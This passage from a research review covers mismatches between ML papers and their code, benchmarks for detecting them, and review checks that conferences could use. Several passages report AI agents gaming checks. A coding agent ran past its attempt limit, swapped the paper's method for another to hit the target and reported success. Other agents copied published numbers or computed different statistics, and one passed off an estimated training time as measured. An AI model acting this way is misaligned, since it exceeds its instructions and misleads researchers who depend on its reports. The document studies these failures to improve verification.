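Other remedies change the ranking step. Comparing every system with every other removes the dependence on a baseline. When Xu and colleagues did this and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Some voting methods don't assume transitivity. One selects the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts, but in the balanced cycle three orders contradict only one verdict each, so there is still no single winner. Gupta and Kumar compared this method and another that allows cycles with simple win rates. For each judge, agreement with the human ranking changed by at most the equivalent of one swapped pair among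 eight systems, and not always for the better.

Huang and colleagues instead reword each prompt several times, count the cycles in the verdicts for each version, and discard the versions with too many before fitting the model. The remaining verdicts fit a ranking better partly because the procedure removed those that fit poorly. Anyone who builds a leaderboard this way should also report how much they discarded.

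Publishing ζ beside the ranking would show readers how cyclic the verdicts were. Pokharel and colleagues recommend computing it first on a small sample, such as 30 items, which takes 435 comparisons. Gupta and Kumar recommend also reporting how many documents have cycles and how the rate varies between them. But a high ζ does not make a ranking correct, because a judge that always chose the longer text would have a ζ of 1. Before Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths of the summaries, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge chose a winner.

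## How often papers and code disagree, and how well it can be detected

Many errors, such as the missing noise in Backpropagation Clipping, are found only because someone happens to compare a program with its paper or with the theory behind it. Nobody knows how many other papers have similar faults. Two studies from 2026 counted discrepancies between papers and their code, but neither count gives a rate for the literature as a whole. One study started from complaints that people had already made, and the other had AI agents read recent papers.

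### Ninety-two confirmed cases

Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, define a paper-code discrepancy as a conflict between the published method and the program, "such that the code does not faithfully reproduce the reported method". The conflict must change the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. They distinguish three types:

- **Difference.** The code does something other than what the paper describes. In one case, the paper defines a confidence score as the average of several correctness scores, but the code returns the highest.
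- **Paper omission.** The code contains an important step that the paper leaves out, such as a function that squeezes a model's scaling factors into the range from 0 to 1.
- **Code omission.** A step in the paper is missing from the code. In one program, each worker should add up gradients from several batches, but the loop stops after the first.

The definition leaves out settings that a user can change without editing the program, routine engineering details and plain bugs.

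Baumgärtner and Gurevych looked for cases in GitHub issues, which are public reports that users file about a project's code. They also looked in reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper, mostly for organized reproducibility challenges.

| Stage | GitHub issues | Reproducibility papers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | 10,636 issues from 1,890 projects | 171 |
| Candidates that a language model picked out | 232 | 132 |
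| Left after the researchers read them | 59 | 65 |
| Confirmed against the paper and the code | 42 | 50 |

Two language models carried out the last step, and the researchers settled the cases where they disagreed. The 92 confirmed cases come from 72 papers. Of these, 51 (55%) are differences, 29 (32%) are paper omissions and 12 (13%) are code omissions. About half of the cases concern the core algorithm (25%) or the loss function (24%), and the rest concern the model's architecture, the data, the training procedure or the evaluation.

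These numbers can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody checked the papers that drew no complaints. A project with few users may have no reported issues, however faulty its code. Some of the projects are also unofficial reimplementations. The share of each type also depends on who found the discrepancies. Half of the cases from reproducibility papers are paper omissions, compared with about a tenth from GitHub.

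Excluding plain bugs makes sense for a study of whether papers describe their code, but it leaves out errors that can ruin a result. In one program from 2026, the code that loads the test images gave all 10,000 the same label. No paper describes such a step, so the error falls outside the definition of a discrepancy. The faulty KL penalty also falls outside it, because the paper and the code agree on the wrong formula. A program with no discrepancies can therefore still lack the property its authors claim.

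### What language models find and miss

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave each paper and its code to 22 language models and asked them to list discrepancies. Another model judged whether each list included the known discrepancy. The best two, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real cases (46.7%). The larger GPT-5 found 41.3%, partly because it listed fewer suspicions per paper. Apart from OpenAI's, no model with downloadable weights found more than 24%.

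The researchers also had GPT-5 plant 543 discrepancies in other projects, including some in physics and biology. GPT-5 found 70.0% of these, but it had written them itself.

Paper omissions were the hardest to find. Across real and planted cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 63% of code omissions, 56% of differences and 42% of paper omissions. A model can look for each of a paper's claims in the code. To find paper omissions it has to start from the code, which is harder because any program contains many details that no paper would mention, and the model has to decide which of them matter.

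Long inputs also made detection harder. GPT-5's success rate on real and planted cases was 77.5% when all the relevant files came within the first 32,000 tokens, and 50.7% when the last of them came after 131,000. Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely missing from their training data, so some of their success on older papers may come from memory. Without the paper, the eight best models still found 20.8% of the real cases on average, compared with 39.9% with it.

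False alarms were less of a problem. The researchers checked 224 reported discrepancies, from 20 of the papers, that matched no known case. They judged 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to be correct, 86% of GPT-5's and 67% of those from a small open model. With these additions, the 20 papers had 129 known discrepancies, an average of more than six each. This average doesn't estimate the rate in papers generally either, because the collection included only papers in which someone had already found a fault, but it does show that the original complaints left out many discrepancies.

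Newer systems do much better. In *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026), GPT-5.4 alone found 58.7% of the 92 real cases, and a system of cooperating agents built on it found 80.4%.

Dude searches in both directions. Some agents list the claims in the paper and look for the matching code, while others list the notable choices in the code and look for them in the paper. A simple version found 75.0% of the cases, but its precision (the share of its reports that were correct) was 74.2%, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.4 alone. The agents reading the code tended to interpret a vague claim in their own way and then report that the code didn't match their interpretation. They also reported trivial details. Dude therefore has an agent on the paper side check each explanation against the text, and discards code details that have little to do with the paper's contribution. These changes raised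 precision to 93.7%.

Part of the gap between Dude's 80.4% and the earlier 46.7% may come from the scoring, since Liu and colleagues used a different model as the judge. A fairer comparison is between Dude and GPT-5.4 alone under the same judge, where Dude scored about 22 percentage points higher. The complaints behind the benchmark are also public, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training. On 20 recent conference papers with no answer key, Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, while GPT-5.4 alone reported 29 valid and 3 invalid.

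### Contradictions in 36 recent papers

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, came closer to a random sample. Of the papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, highlighted in 2026, 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. They drew 50 of these at random and kept the 36 they could run. AI agents then compared the code with the text. To record a contradiction, an agent had to point to an explicit statement in the paper and to code that did something else.

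The agents recorded 238 contradictions. Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), training objectives and data handling account for about 40 each, followed by architecture (33), evaluation procedure (30), training procedure (22) and metrics (21). In one paper the learning rate is 0.0001, but the released code uses 0.001. In another, the training objective uses a distance, but the code uses its square. The derivative with respect to a distance d is 1 for d and 2d for d², so the code gives large errors more weight and small errors less.

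Wang and colleagues warn that these findings are "neither human-validated error rates nor explanations of the measured gains" in the rest of their study. The agents only read the code and did not measure how any contradiction affected a score. The total also can't be compared directly with SciCoQA's, which leaves out many mismatched settings. SciCoQA's findings are confirmed, but they come from a biased selection of papers, and Wang and colleagues' selection is fairer.

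Many of the contradictions may barely affect the scores. Five people, with help from coding agents, tried to reproduce 1,463 results from the 36 papers, following the paper wherever it conflicted with the code. They matched the published number for 1,029 results, within a tolerance based on the spread of their own runs, and failed for 434. The contradictions concern 669 results, so at least 235 of those matched, even if all 434 failures were among them.

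### Social science: faults of the paper and faults of the code

When a reimplementation gives different numbers, the cause may be the original code, an incomplete paper or a mistake by the second team. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the possible causes by using 48 economics and political science papers whose results people had already reproduced with the original code, so code that no longer runs can't explain the differences.

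Their AI agents had no access to that code or the paper. They received the data, a summary of the methods, and copies of the results tables with the numbers removed, and wrote new programs to fill in the tables. The best system, GPT-5.4 running in a program called OpenCode, got the sign right for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. More than 80% of the system's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published values, using the original standard errors.

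Another agent then compared the new code with the original code and traced each important difference to its source. It attributed the largest share to papers that described their own code incompletely or wrongly. In one dataset, the value 200 stood for Democrats, but this wasn't in the paper. An agent that guessed 100 got worse results than one that guessed 200. The next largest share came from the agents' mistakes, and other differences came from missing data or faulty summaries of the methods.

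These labels are only a rough guide. People who checked a sample of 49 confirmed 33 and were unsure about 10. The category for faulty descriptions includes papers that leave something out and papers that contradict their code. When a paper and its code conflict, comparing them can't show which one the authors intended.

*PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to look for faults in a paper's code. The agents re-run the code, compare its output with the published tables and figures, and inspect the scripts for logical errors. The final score combines how closely the output matches with the quality of the code, so a paper can lose marks even if the re-run reproduces every number.

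In some studies the paper and the code agree, but the analysis is doubtful. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, by Gao and Xiao (2026), agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten studies they were given from a management journal. Separate agents then rated the choices behind each analysis and judged the main one invalid in three studies. One of these had selected its sample using a variable that the treatment could have changed, which can create or hide an effect. The ratings are the agents' own, and outsiders can't easily check them because Gao and Xiao don't name the studies.

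### The right number from a different method

AI agents now write a good deal of research code, and the easiest ways to grade it are to check whether it runs and whether it reaches the published number. Neither check shows that the code implements the paper's method, since many different programs can reach the same accuracy. An agent that can see the target can also keep changing its program until the score is close enough to pass. In early tests by Kohler and colleagues, agents that could see the published results often copied them, so the final version hid the numbers.

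In *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations*, Suwannik (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to reproduce results from eleven papers and then beat them, stopping as soon as it succeeded. It reported success every time. But Suwannik reports that in the graph-learning task, it failed for 20 attempts, continued past the limit in its instructions, and then gained 8% in accuracy by replacing the paper's method with another one. A check of accuracy alone would have accepted the new program as an implementation of the original method. The gains are also uncertain because Suwannik did not run any of the programs independently.

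Wang and colleagues measured how often AI agents reach the right number in the wrong way. Four models tried to reproduce the 1,029 results that people had matched. Working from the authors' code, the models produced 3,473 matching numbers. An AI auditor, OpenAI's Codex, inspected the programs and logs and rejected 330 of these matches (9.5%), for reasons such as copying a published value or computing a different statistic.

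A second auditor, Claude, rejected only 164 of the same numbers, so the rate depends heavily on the auditor. People checked 818 outcomes by hand and found 39 invalid ones. Codex had caught 31 of these and Claude 24, with four false alarms each. When Wang and colleagues gave the agents repaired code with clear instructions, Codex rejected only 1% of the matching numbers, so many of the shortcuts were probably a response to code that was hard to run. Some shortcuts remained with the repaired code. In one run, an agent reported a training time of 206 seconds, which it had estimated by scaling up the time for part of the data. The measured time was 32.5 seconds.

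PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reimplement machine learning papers, grades the code against a detailed checklist for each paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that such checklists work well for catching implementation differences but take a lot of work to write.

### What journals and conferences could check

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a conference should require with a paper. Releasing code is the most popular option, because it lets anyone look for discrepancies and bugs, including ones reviewers didn't think of. Some venues, such as the database conference VLDB, require it. Most large machine learning conferences only encourage it, and their reviewers don't have to read the code.

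In September 2026, Hicsonmez and colleagues reported that code release had begun to decline. They used a language model to search the papers accepted at five conferences for working code. The table compares shares calculated from their counts for 2025 and for each conference's previous edition (2023 for ICCV, 2024 for the others).

| Conference | Any training or test code | Training code |
|---|---|---|
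| CVPR | 46.2% → 44.1% | 43.2% → 38.7% |
| ICCV | 47.9% → 41.0% | 46.0% → 35.0% |
| ICLR | 52.2% → 51.3% | 48.6% → 45.2% |
| ICML | 43.7% → 44.5% | 40.2% → 39.4% |
| NeurIPS | 50.9% → 49.3% | 47.1% → 36.4% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked drop at every conference, but in their own counts the share of papers with any code rose slightly at ICML and hardly changed at ICLR. The decline in training code is clearer. It is also more worrying, because test code doesn't show how a model was trained. Some of the decline may be temporary, since many authors upload their code late and the team seems to have collected its data in early 2026, only weeks after NeurIPS 2025.

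Legal or commercial reasons sometimes prevent authors from releasing code, so Hicsonmez and colleagues propose two lighter checks. The first uses training logs, the automatic records of settings, losses and scores that most teams already keep. Logs rarely contain secrets, and they make it harder to invent a result. A reviewer can compare the number of training steps with the stated amount of data, or notice that the authors picked the best of several runs. But a log doesn't show whether the loss it records is the one described in the paper.

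In the second check, authors submit their model's outputs with the evaluation code, and a reviewer recomputes the scores. Five experienced reviewers needed about five minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 minutes for a long one. Recomputing the scores catches copying mistakes and missing test examples with little effort. It would catch a faulty metric, such as one of the many versions of ROUGE, only if the reviewer examined the scoring program or used a trusted one instead. Authors could also forge the outputs.

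Independent reimplementation is a much stronger test, because new code is unlikely to repeat the original bugs, and writing it shows whether the paper contains enough information. In 2019 Edward Raff reported trying to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, 63.5% of the attempts succeeded, and the figure rose to 85% when the original authors helped. That much work is unrealistic for every submission. AI agents are reducing the effort, but they are not yet consistent. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the same task with the same agent, 25% to 32% of the coefficients changed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A careless reimplementation can also misrepresent a good method, as happened with GRU4Rec.

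The September proposal doesn't include property tests, and Hicsonmez and colleagues state that their ratings would not certify that the training code is correct. The best argument for property tests is that they check what the authors promise. For instance, a privacy audit refuted a guarantee after a successful re-run had failed to reveal the problem. But each property needs its own test, and passing one doesn't always prove that the property holds. Many papers also claim only a better score, which leaves little for such a test to check. A conference could require property tests only for papers that claim a guarantee.

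The checks catch different errors:

| Error | Reading the code | Logs | Recomputed metrics | Reimplementation | Property test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The published score doesn't match the output | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| The scoring program computes another metric | Yes | No | With a trusted program | Sometimes | Yes, if it tests the scorer |
| The training code differs from the paper or has a bug | Yes | Sometimes | No | Often | If the property fails |
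| Paper and code agree, but an assumption fails | If the reader knows the theory | No | No | Rarely | Often |

Some researchers oppose strict requirements. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Chris Drummond, who argues that if code were compulsory, papers would be judged by narrow technical criteria, and that misconduct does little damage in practice. The concern about rejecting a good idea over untidy code is fair, but his argument is less convincing for honest mistakes, which other teams may copy for years.

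Hicsonmez and colleagues think fully comparing a paper with its code is too much work for reviewers, but they expect automated systems to provide reliable reports soon. Dude's results suggest such reports would already be useful, though Dude missed about a fifth of the known cases. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed discrepancies more serious than false alarms, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but has little reason to keep looking after a clean report.
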